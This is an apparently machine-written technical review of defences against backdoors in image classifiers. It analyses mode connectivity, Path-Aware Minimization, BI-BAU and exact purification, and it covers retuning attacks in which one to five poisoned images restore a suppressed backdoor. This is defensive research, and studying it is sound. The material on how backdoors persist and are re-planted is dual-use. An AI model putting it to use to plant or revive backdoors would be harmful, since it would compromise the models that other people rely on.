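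This rule simplifies a known result about how networks learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. They showed that, from suitable starting weights, each association the network learns reduces to two such numbers:

$$\tau\,\dot a = b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\,\dot b = a\,(s-ab)$$

The dots denote rates of change during training, s is the strength of the association in the training data, and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The illustration treats the bracket as constant, which is roughly right while ab is far below s. Since each number grows in proportion to the other, a pair that starts near zero grows slowly at first and then quickly. Starting even closer to zero delays this only a little. From a = b = 0.01, the backdoor in the illustration fires after 21 steps instead of 11.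 A clean network can therefore still learn a backdoor, but slowly, which fits the narrow range of doses at which the retuning attack is informative.

Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a simulated nonlinear network, though they expected the match to depend on the problem. An image classifier has many layers and many possible routes from the trigger to the output. The two-number model makes fast re-learning easier to understand, but it doesn't show that a surviving detector is the cause.

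### Linear mode connectivity

Min and colleagues wanted to explain why exact purification resists retuning when other methods with an equally low ASR do not. They used linear mode connectivity, which compares two networks of the same architecture by mixing their weights. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored model and W₁ those of the purified one. The mixtures and their error are

$$W=(1-t)W_0+tW_1,\qquad \mathcal{E}_t=\mathcal{E}\big((1-t)W_0+tW_1;\,D\big),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

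where $\mathcal{E}$ is the error rate on a test set D. At t = 0 the mixture is the backdoored model, and at t = 1 it is the purified one. At t = 0.3, each weight is 70% of its backdoored value plus 30% of its purified value. Nobody trains these mixtures. Researchers only test them, and the error at each t gives a curve.

The standard definition of linear mode connectivity comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). The height of the error barrier between two networks is the highest error anywhere on the line between them, minus the average error of the two endpoints. The networks are linearly mode connected if this height is close to zero, in practice below two percentage points. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of one network on the same data in different random orders. When the copies separated before any training,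 both learned the task, but mixtures of their weights did no better than random guessing in all except the smallest network. When copies of a ResNet-20 separated after 3% of the training on CIFAR-10, the barrier was gone.

Purification starts from a fully trained model, so one would expect the purified model to stay connected to it on ordinary images. Min and colleagues found almost no barrier between the two models on clean test images for a range of purification methods. The differences appear on images that carry the trigger.

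### The backdoor-connected path

The backdoor-connected path is the straight line between the backdoored and the purified weights, and the models along it are tested on triggered images. Min and colleagues plot the backdoor error (one minus the ASR) against t, the purified weights' share of the mixture. Averaged over the attacks, models from ordinary purification methods regain more than 20% ASR when t falls below 0.5. With exact purification, the ASR is still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor error remains high until t is below about 0.2.

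From this they conclude that ordinary purification methods stop too early, at weights that have a low ASR but are still close to the backdoored model along the path. Retuning then has to move the weights only a short distance to restore the backdoor. Exact purification moves the model further along the path, and retuning on a few poisoned images can't restore the backdoor from there.

They also plotted the lines from the other purified models to the exactly purified one. The ASR stayed low along the whole of each line. They take this to mean that all the purified models lie in one loss basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, while the backdoored model lies in another. If so, being in the same basin as the exactly purified model does not protect a model from retuning.

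In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) found the same kind of variety among language models that had unlearned part of their training data. They connected pairs of these models by curves and tested points along them. On one curve, the scores for forgotten and retained knowledge barely changed, which puts the models in the same basin by those measures, but a measure of how much the model leaked about its training data swung between −100 and +100.

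The claim about two separate basins is weaker than it sounds, because Min and colleagues use "barrier" more loosely than Frankle and colleagues do. The backdoor error is close to 0% at the backdoored end and close to 100% at the purified end. Even a smooth rise between them gives a barrier of about 50 points by the standard formula, because the error peaks near 100% and the endpoints average about 50%. Any purification that lowers the ASR will produce such a barrier. Exact purification differs in where on the path the ASR returns, so the argument has to rest on that difference.

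### What position on the path can miss

The value of t is a fraction of the way to a particular purified model, not a distance. If the backdoor worked within the same distance of W₀ in every direction, it would stop working at t = 0.2 on one line and t = 0.5 on another only if the first line were two and a half times as long. The result about the path would then only reflect how far exact purification moves the weights. Min and colleagues plot the ASR against t, not distance, so their curves can't show whether this is the case.

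The two-number illustration shows what else can go wrong. Let the backdoored model have a = 2 and b = 1, so ab = 2 and the backdoor works. The table compares four possible results of purification. A smaller t in the last column is better for the defender.

| After purification | a | b | Steps until the backdoor fires again | Distance from the backdoored model | Backdoor fires on the path up to t |
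|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link cut, detector kept | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Link reversed, detector kept | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Both near zero, as in a clean model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| Detector with its sign flipped, link cut | −2 | 0 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.19 |

Reversing the link gives a better path than reducing both numbers to near zero, but the backdoor returns in 4 steps instead of 11. The last model looks best by both path and distance, yet its backdoor returns in one step. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves their product unchanged, so a model with a = −2 and b = −1 has the same backdoor as the original, and cutting its link removes the backdoor no more thoroughly than cutting the original's.

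Real networks have a similar symmetry. If the neurons in a layer are reordered, and the connections to the next layer are reordered to match, the network gives the same output for every input. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) reorder a backdoored network so that its internal features line up as badly as possible with those of the original. The copy has the same backdoor but lies in a different loss basin. A large distance between the backdoored and purified models, or a barrier on the straight line between them, therefore does not prove that the backdoor was removed. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder neurons, so this matters more for what these measurements can prove in principle than for the five methods that Min and colleagues tested.

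Peng and colleagues use the reordered copy for purification. With a small clean set, they train a curve between the two copies and take a model from the middle, where the loss on poisoned samples is high. A second curve then restores clean accuracy. *Mode connectivity repair*, an older method, also looks for a clean model on a curve. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) first tested it by connecting two backdoored models using a limited amount of clean data, and most of the models between the ends resisted the trigger. But the method failed when Peng and colleagues connected a model backdoored with SSBA to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself. The backdoor kept working along the curve, which they attribute to both ends lying in the same basin. Their own guarantee is also limited, because it only raises an upper bound on the loss for poisoned samples,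 which allows a higher loss but doesn't ensure it.

Other work links barriers to the features a network relies on. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added small boxes to CIFAR-10 images at positions that revealed the class. The boxes resemble a BadNets patch, except that each class had its own position. Only networks trained with the boxes relied on them. No straight low-error line connected these networks to ones trained without the boxes, even after the researchers matched their neurons, though curved low-error paths were easy to find. Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier remains on the straight line after this matching, the two networks use different mechanisms. They add that ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce a model with no such barrier between it and the original, and so may leave the reliance on the boxes in place.

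That fits the poor record of fine-tuning against backdoors, but while a barrier indicates different mechanisms, the absence of one does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. Their definition of a mechanism is also too coarse here, because it counts two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. A purified model that ignores the trigger therefore counts as handling it in the same way as a clean model, even if the purified model would re-learn the backdoor from one image.

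### Cause or correlate

Along the path from the purified model back to the backdoored one, exact purification keeps the attack success rate low for the longest stretch, and it also resists retuning. That distance might itself protect the model. But both results could also come from the training, since exact purification is the only one of these methods that trains on the real trigger with correct labels. Such training might weaken the detector or teach the model to ignore its output, and the longer path would then be a side effect. With only one resistant method and five vulnerable ones, we can't tell from the curves which explanation is right.

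Research on unlearning has compared more methods. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget 500 unusual training images and then fine-tuned the classifiers again. With several methods, fine-tuning on other training images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%. A network that had never seen the forgotten images stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

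The barrier on the line to the original model and the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, both helped predict which models would resist re-learning. Models with no barrier, such as those from the method SCRUB, recovered easily, while the more resistant ones had a barrier and were further from the original. Distance was the more reliable predictor.

Siddiqui and colleagues then manipulated each property. To create a barrier, they used connectivity-based fine-tuning, a method from Lubana and colleagues that raises the loss at the midpoint of the line. To create distance, they either rewarded it directly in the training objective or added random noise to all the weights and repaired the damage by fine-tuning. Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a larger barrier than other methods had, but it left the model relatively close to the original and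 protected it less than either way of creating distance. This is evidence that the barrier itself is not what protects a model. The most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy, so some of the protection came with a loss of ordinary performance.

These experiments concern individual training images, and the researchers had nearly the whole training set. Someone purifying a backdoored model usually has only a few per cent of the training set and none of the poisoned images. Still, the experiments make distance a serious alternative to the path as an explanation.

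Cheng and Amiri examined the straight line in weight space from an original language model to its unlearned version. The model behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and forgetting set in only beyond a threshold. On a benchmark of news articles and books, the ability to reproduce passages word for word declined earlier than the ability to answer questions about them. They describe this as "first suppress, then unlearn". It supports the idea that a model can stop at a point where the visible behaviour is gone but much of what underlies it remains. However, they observed this pattern in mixtures of two finished models, and training need not pass through those mixtures.

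### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues tested their explanation by building a method on it. If purified models re-learn quickly because they stop too close to the backdoored model on the path, pushing them further along it should make them resist. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) does this with the objective

$$\min_{W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r\cup D_t}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_d}{\|W_d\|_2};\,x\Big),\,y\right)\right],\qquad W_d=W_0-W$$

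W denotes the current weights and W₀ the weights of the backdoored model, so $W_d$ points from the current model back to the backdoored one. Dividing $W_d$ by its length leaves only its direction, and the step size ρ sets how far to move. $D_t$ contains clean images and $D_r$ contains images with a reconstructed trigger, both with correct labels. $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Minimizing the objective therefore trains the model to classify these images correctly when its weights are moved a distance ρ toward those of the backdoored model.

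Training starts from the backdoored weights, and each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images from the two sets.
2. Compute the direction from the current weights to the backdoored weights.
3. Move a temporary copy of the model a distance ρ in that direction.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at the copy, and apply it to the current weights.

FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a shifted copy of the weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most. PAM always shifts them towards the backdoored model, where the trigger still works better and there is more for the gradient to correct. PAM's algorithm, as printed, does not define this direction for the first update, because the current and backdoored weights are then identical, so an implementation has to handle that step separately. Until the model has moved a distance ρ from its start, the shifted copy also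 lies beyond the backdoored model instead of between it and the current model.

Once the model has moved further than that, PAM returns a model that lies a distance ρ beyond the copy on the same line. The copy is the model that learns to ignore the trigger. In the two-number illustration, ordinary fine-tuning might take the backdoored model from b = 1 to b = 0. With ρ = 1, PAM would put the copy at b = 0 and return a model with b = −1. That model needs four steps to re-learn the backdoor instead of one, but its detector is intact. Better resistance to re-learning after PAM could therefore mean that the backdoor was removed or that it was suppressed more strongly.

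PAM depends heavily on the reconstructed triggers, which Min and colleagues take from BTI-DBF. There is almost no clean barrier between the backdoored and the purified models, so the mixtures already classify clean images well, and a gradient computed on those images contains little information about the backdoor. That information has to come from the reconstructed triggers. The reconstructions don't have to be perfect, since PAM resists retuning much better than BTI-DBF does with the same kind of images. But if they miss the real trigger altogether, PAM pushes the model away from behaviour that has little to do with the backdoor.

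### Results after retuning

Min and colleagues tested PAM against the same retuning attack as the other methods. The table gives percentages averaged over the attacks in each setting, and the attack on which PAM did worst.

| Setting | Clean accuracy, backdoored → PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning | Worst attack after retuning | Exact purification after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
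| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% | 94.57 → 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 8.31 (LC) | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 92.03 → 92.25 | 1.41 | 3.73 | 7.44 (Blended) | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% | 94.14 → 92.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 14.23 (SSBA) | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% | 89.60 → 87.76 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 9.39 (LC) | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 78.83 → 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.95 (SSBA) | 0.50 |
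| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% | 73.10 → 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 14.26 (SSBA) | 0.88 |

On ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the attack success rate after retuning averaged 4.55% for PAM and between 84% and 98% for the five earlier methods. In five of the six settings, even PAM's worst result is far below those of the other methods on the same attack. With SSBA on ResNet-50, for example, PAM ended at 14.23% and the others at 69% or more. The exception is the label-consistent attack on DenseNet-161, where PAM ended at 9.39% and FT-SAM at 12.23%.

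Several results still fall short of the clean-model standard. After re-learning SSBA, the PAM-purified ResNet-50 ended about 11 percentage points above the clean model, which reached 3.03%. The gap is about the same for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet. On that dataset, re-learning BadNets after PAM raised the attack success rate from 0.06% to 7.81%, while the clean model reached 0.76%. These gaps are too large to dismiss, although some of the smaller ones elsewhere are within the noise of the clean-model control.

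The paper's summary sentences are more favourable than its tables. Min and colleagues write that the average ASR after retuning is below 4.5% across all three datasets. That is true of a single average pooled over the datasets, but Tiny-ImageNet alone is at 7.48%, and three of the four CIFAR-10 settings are slightly above 4.5%. They also write that PAM brings the ASR below 2% on all three datasets before retuning, but the average for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning is 2.24%, and individual attacks reach almost 5%.

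The difference in clean accuracy matters more. The reported drop of only around 2% is for CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. The drop is 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, where exact purification lost only 2.4. Most of PAM's loss on Tiny-ImageNet probably comes from the reconstructed triggers rather than the path step, because BTI-DBF alone averaged 68.7% clean accuracy, only half a point more than PAM.

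### How far PAM supports the explanation

The step size gives the best evidence that the push along the path matters. Min and colleagues varied ρ for the Blended attack on ResNet-18:

| Step size ρ | Clean accuracy after PAM (%) | ASR after PAM (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
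| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A larger step gives more resistance and a higher backdoor error along the path, as we would expect if moving further along the path caused the resistance. In the rows for 0.3 and 0.5, the ASR is nearly the same before retuning but differs by a factor of almost four afterwards. Clean accuracy falls by two points over the whole range.

However, a larger ρ probably also increases the total distance from the backdoored model, so the table can't show whether direction or distance explains the resistance to retuning. A useful control would move a purified model the same distance in a random direction, repair its clean accuracy and retune it. The closest test to this is fine-tuning on BTI-DBF's triggers with a sharpness-aware optimiser, which failed to resist retuning. This suggests that looking at nearby weights in general is not enough. But on Blended, the ASR was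 still 42% before retuning, so this combination had not suppressed the backdoor for that attack.

At ρ = 0.9, the retuned ASR is 0.30%, even lower than the clean model's. PAM may have pushed the model past neutral, as in the illustration with b = −1, but the difference could also be noise between retuning runs.

The choice of ρ also makes the main results somewhat optimistic. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. They used 0.4 for every attack on the other two datasets. Someone with a suspect model doesn't know which attack it contains, so they couldn't choose ρ by attack. Min and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't require knowing the attack: pick a step size that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold such as 92%. The threshold would have to change with the model, since the untreated DenseNet-161 was already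 below 92%. Min and colleagues report retuned ASRs for different step sizes only for Blended, so it isn't clear how much protection against BadNets would remain at 0.5.

PAM can make a purified model much harder to re-infect without knowing the real trigger, so moving the model's weights further from the backdoored weights is a promising approach. Its effectiveness should depend on how well BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested PAM on a wider range of attacks and found much weaker protection.

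## Removal as forgetting, and a second set of retuning results

PAM pushes a model away from its backdoored weights, but distance alone doesn't determine what the model loses. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tried to derive the right direction to move the weights from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Training on a new task often ruins a model's performance on earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it, but purification requires the model to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

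### Three tasks in sequence

In this account, a purified model has gone through three tasks. It learns to classify ordinary images in the clean task and to give the attacker's output on triggered images in the backdoor task, and the unlearning task is the purification. Let $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ be the weights after each task. Zhu and colleagues call the unlearning complete if

$$f(x;\theta_u)=f(x;\theta_c)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X_c \text{ and } X_b$$

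where f is the model's output, $X_c$ holds clean images and $X_b$ holds triggered ones. The purified model must match the clean model on both.

This definition is stricter than a low attack success rate. The output f contains a score for every class, while ASR depends only on which class scores highest. A purified model that ranks the target class a close second on every triggered image has an ASR of zero but doesn't meet the definition. However, the definition covers only outputs, so it doesn't directly require the two models to respond the same way to further training. In the two-number illustration, the model that keeps its detector but loses its link nearly matches the clean model's output, yet its backdoor returns after one step.

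Zhu and colleagues put the clean task first partly for convenience. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that a network training on mixed data learns the backdoor first. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, BadNets had an ASR of 100%, while clean accuracy was 71% and later reached 94%. Zhu and colleagues argue that the order doesn't matter if the two tasks barely interfere. To check this, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean data with ten poisoned images mixed in, and then on the full poisoned set with a tenth of the clean data. It ended with about the same clean accuracy and ASR as usual. They ran this check only with BadNets, which, of the 14 attacks that Zhang and colleagues measured, interferes least with the clean task.

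### Which way to move the weights

Learning the backdoor shifts the weights from $\theta_c$ to $\theta_b$. The obvious way to undo this is to move them back the same distance. If moving along that line doesn't affect predictions on clean images, the model loses the backdoor and keeps its accuracy. Unlearning should therefore move the weights opposite to the backdoor's direction and orthogonal to the directions that matter for the clean task.

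To put this in symbols, Zhu and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ describes how the output for image x responds to a small change in each weight. The approximation, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, assumes that this gradient stays fixed during training. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used the same framework to show that forgetting gets worse the more closely two tasks align. Zhu and colleagues take their measure of forgetting from that work, the summed squared change in the outputs:

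$$\Delta(X)=\sum_{x\in X}\big[f(x;\theta_u)-f(x;\theta_c)\big]^2=\sum_{x\in X}\Big[\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\big((\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\big)\Big]^2$$

Unlearning is complete when Δ is zero on both triggered and clean images. On triggered images, this happens if the unlearning step exactly reverses the backdoor step, $\theta_u-\theta_b=-(\theta_b-\theta_c)$. On clean images, the backdoor step contributes nothing if it is orthogonal to their gradients, and the unlearning step must then be orthogonal to them too.

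Zhu and colleagues present the reversal as necessary, but their algebra shows only that it is sufficient. Δ is also zero on triggered images whenever the total shift $\theta_u-\theta_c$ is at right angles to the gradients of those images, and in a network with 11 million weights many shifts satisfy this. A model can therefore meet the definition without the reversal.

The same reasoning explains why fine-tuning on clean images may barely affect a backdoor. If clean training moves the weights by a step $d$, and $\nabla f(x_b)\cdot d=0$ for a triggered image $x_b$, the output for $x_b$ doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the clean phase of the original training, and it applies equally to later fine-tuning. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains more simply that a well-trained model already has a small loss on clean images, so fine-tuning hardly moves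 the weights.

Their method, SEAM, deliberately creates a large loss by training the model on clean images with random wrong labels until accuracy collapses. It then retrains the model on the correct labels, which restores the clean task but not the backdoor. They also analysed backdoor removal as continual learning in a linearised network, four years before the 2026 study that claimed to be the first to examine the problem systematically in this way.

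The linear approximation seriously limits what the theory can explain. With fixed gradients, the speed of learning depends only on a model's current outputs. If a purified model and a clean model agreed on all the images used for retuning and testing, they would re-learn the backdoor at exactly the same rate. This would be true even if a detector survived in the purified model, because a detector speeds up re-learning by making the gradient for the link larger, which the approximation rules out. The theory can thus explain fast re-learning only through differences in output that ASR misses, such as a target class in close second place.

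### Attacks that overlap with the clean task

The other weak point is orthogonality, which holds only roughly. Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average gradient on 1,024 clean images and that on 1,024 triggered ones, and counted about 70° as orthogonal in practice. They also measured linearity, which is how well a straight-line relation predicts changes in output from changes in input, within the part of the network that carries the backdoor. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. These are some of their results for a fully trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

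| Attack | Angle between gradients | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 |
| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 |
| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 |

WaNet warps the image slightly, and Composite's trigger is a combination of ordinary image features. Removal methods did much worse on attacks with low values. Fine-Pruning left BadNets with an ASR of 1.5% but Refool with 99.9%. SEAM, the best of the four removal methods on Refool, still left an ASR of 27%. Zhu and colleagues list SIG among the attacks with low orthogonality, but by this measurement its angle is normal and only its linearity is low.

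The theory allows for these results, even though they seem to contradict it. If orthogonality protects a backdoor from clean training, an attack that overlaps with the clean task should be easier to remove. But Zhang and colleagues derived only an upper bound on the backdoor's loss after clean training, which grows with the squared overlap between clean and triggered gradients. A small overlap therefore guarantees that the backdoor survives, while a large one only makes it possible for the backdoor to fade. Because the overlap is squared, the bound also doesn't show whether clean training weakens or strengthens the backdoor. Narcissus, for example, reinforces features that the network already associates with the target class, so training on clean images of that class may well help preserve the backdoor. Overlap also makes the backdoor harder for pruning methods to locate, and a step that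 reverses the backdoor will disturb the clean task.

### How BI-BAU imitates the unknown trigger

Zhu and colleagues based a purification method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), on this account. Like I-BAU and SAU, it alternates between altering clean images and training the model to classify the altered images correctly. BI-BAU searches for images that, like real triggered images, would get the target label from the backdoored model and their true label from a clean model, whereas SAU searches for images that fool both the backdoored model and the partly purified one.

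The defender has no clean model and uses the partly purified model instead, which should become a better substitute as training goes on. At the start, this model is identical to the backdoored one, so the search requires one model to give the same image two different labels. That becomes possible only as training changes the purified model's weights.

For a clean image x with label y, the search maximises

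$$-\mathcal{L}\big(f_b(\tilde x),y_t\big)-\lambda_1\,\ell_{kd}+\lambda_2\Big[\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\,w_b-w\rangle-\cos\big(\beta+k\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered image, $f_b$ the backdoored model, $y_t$ the target class and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss, so the first term favours images that trigger the backdoor. The term $\ell_{kd}$ keeps the original content recognisable. It is small when the current model still gives $\tilde x$ the right label and responds to it much as the backdoored model responds to the unaltered $x$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1.

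The bracket is meant to supply the direction from the theory. z is the vector of features just before the final layer, and $w_b$ and w are the final-layer weights of the backdoored and the current model. The inner product is large when the alteration shifts the features along the difference between those weights, a proxy for the backdoor's gradient direction. β is the angle between the feature shift and the clean features. With k = 1, the cosine term favours a shift perpendicular to the clean features, which protects clean accuracy. With k = 0, it favours a shift directly against them, which gives a stronger attack but damages the image's ordinary content. The search takes 20 steps and can change each pixel by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

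The method then updates the weights θ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\frac{\gamma_1}{1+d^{\top}F_u\,d}+\gamma_2\,d^{\top}F_c\,d,\qquad d=\theta_b-\theta$$

The first two terms are the losses on clean and altered images. The matrices $F_c$ and $F_u$ measure how strongly the outputs on clean and altered images depend on the weights. The last term penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images. The fraction shrinks as the weights move away from their backdoored values in directions that matter for the altered images, so it encourages change where the backdoor probably lies. The factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance these two terms.

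This targeted version assumes that the defender knows the attacker's target class. An untargeted version does not need this assumption and accepts any altered image that the backdoored model misclassifies. It is more realistic, and on CIFAR-10 it also works better.

### Retuning across ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues purified ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and retuned them with one to five poisoned images. They used ten attacks, only three of which Min and colleagues had tested. The ten were BadNets, Blended, SSBA, WaNet, Input-aware, Refool, SIG, Narcissus and two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The adaptive attacks keep the correct label on some triggered training images and use a weaker trigger in training than in the attack itself. This mixes the features of triggered and clean images. The table gives averages over all ten attacks, in percent. RNP is another pruning method.

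| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | Highest after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, untreated | 90.32 | 97.00 | – | – |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 96.90 (BadNets) |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 | 97.70 (WaNet) |
| RNP | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 | 99.84 (Narcissus) |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 99.34 (Narcissus) |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 82.50 (Refool) |
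| BI-BAU, targeted | 83.57 | 3.97 | 16.74 | 64.24 (SIG) |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 33.77 (SIG) |
| Exact purification | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 70.80 (Refool) |

The main finding of 2024, that low attack success rates (ASRs) after purification often don't last, holds on a wider set of attacks. PAM reduced the ASR of Narcissus to 0.00%, and two poisoned images brought it back to 72.66%. But the averages also include backdoors that purification never removed. ANP left Narcissus at 97.52%, so its 99.34% after retuning isn't re-learning. On the six attacks that ANP had reduced below 5%, the ASR after retuning averaged 35%.

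BI-BAU resists retuning much better than the other practical methods, especially on attacks that overlap with the clean task. On Refool, its ASR after retuning was 11.60%, compared with 82.50% for PAM. However, it lowers clean accuracy by 6.1 points, twice as much as exact purification does. Zhu and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against BI-BAU that pull the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. Under these attacks, the ASR after retuning stayed at 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

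The untargeted version did worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Its ASR averaged 31.91% after retuning, with 96.72% for SIG and 66.68% for Narcissus, and clean accuracy fell from 47.8% to 36.3%. The targeted version's ASR averaged 13.53% on the same dataset. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that BI-BAU consistently keeps the ASR low under retuning.

They also tested BI-BAU on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, added a classifier, and planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The untargeted version reduced the average ASR to 5.40%, and retuning raised it to 19.30%. For the targeted version, the figures were 2.94% and 18.45%. Clean accuracy dropped by 8.1 points with the untargeted version and 5.7 with the targeted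 one. The averages don't show an odd reversal on BadNets, where the untargeted version ended at 54.98% and the targeted one at 0.76%. They report no results for other purification methods or exact purification on this network, so it is hard to say whether 19% is good or bad for a transformer.

Another experiment used CLIP to match images with captions. The purification method CleanCLIP partly suppressed the BadNets backdoor, but retuning brought the ASR back up to 42.70%. BI-BAU kept the ASR low.

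### How far the results support the theory

In an ablation on four attacks, Zhu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with versions that add some or all of BI-BAU's extra terms. Adversarial training alone left an average ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retuning. Adding the two terms that target the backdoor (the bracket in the search and the fraction in the weight update) reduced the ASR after retuning to 6.82%. Adding only the two terms that protect clean accuracy raised it to 74.62%. With the full method, it was 5.50%.

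The terms aimed at the backdoor therefore account for nearly all the resistance. But Zhu and colleagues switched both terms on together, and only the first concerns the direction in which an altered image shifts the features. The second rewards distance from the backdoored weights, which experiments on unlearning had linked to resistance. Testing each term separately would show whether BI-BAU works because its altered images imitate the trigger or because its weights end up further from the backdoored ones.

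The settings also depended on the attack. Zhu and colleagues used k = 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks. For the five attacks with a lower k, they also used a learning rate five times as high and cut the weight on protecting clean accuracy to a hundredth. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't match these settings, or PAM's step size, to it, so the results for both methods are probably better than a real defender would get.

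### Exact purification and Refool

Exact purification had resisted retuning in every setting that Min and colleagues tested. Here it reduced Refool's attack success rate to 2.60%, but retuning with two poisoned images raised the rate to 70.80%. That result accounts for most of exact purification's 10.04% average after retuning. Without Refool, exact purification averages 3.3% and untargeted BI-BAU 12.6%, so the claim that BI-BAU closely approximates exact purification depends on the Refool result.

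Results on the other two datasets count against one possible explanation, that Refool is too entangled with ordinary features for any fine-tuning to remove. Reflections do occur in normal photographs, and the angle for Refool is among the lowest that Zhang and colleagues measured. But after exact purification, retuning brought Refool's attack success rate back to only 0.10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.01% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, even though the GTSRB test used five poisoned images instead of two.

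Exact purification also fails against different attacks on different datasets. After retuning, SSBA's ASR was 26.10% on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% on the other two datasets, while Blended's stayed at 0.00% on CIFAR-10 but rose to 42.30% on Tiny-ImageNet. This looks more like variation between runs than a property of one attack. Runs do vary in this study. Two of its tables include BTI-DBF against Blended on the same network and dataset, before any retuning, and the ASR is 5.60% in one and 82.60% in the other.

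Exact purification lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points on the other nine attacks but by only 0.25 points on Refool, where it also left the highest ASR before retuning. The weights may have moved less in the Refool run, which would have suppressed the backdoor by a smaller margin.

It's also possible that a clean model would learn Refool almost as easily. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models resist retuning under the same settings, but none of their tables includes a retuned clean model. Other purified models are a partial substitute. BI-BAU ended at 11.60% on Refool and RNP at 26.98%, so two Refool images don't plant the backdoor in every network. A clean model could still behave differently from these, especially from BI-BAU, whose adversarial training may slow the learning of new triggers.

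### ANP and BadNets

The two studies' results differ most on an easy attack. The next table compares results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Both studies retuned with five poisoned images for BadNets and one for Blended. Each cell gives the ASR in percent before and after retuning.

| Method | BadNets, 2024 | BadNets, 2026 | Blended, 2024 | Blended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.60 → 100 | 0.60 → 3.60 | 0.07 → 76.96 | 4.30 → 27.50 |
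| BTI-DBF | 1.69 → 100 | 5.40 → 88.60 | 0.67 → 83.43 | 82.60 → 96.50 |
| PAM | 1.73 → 1.47 | 0.00 → 58.10 | 0.22 → 7.44 | 0.40 → 20.00 |
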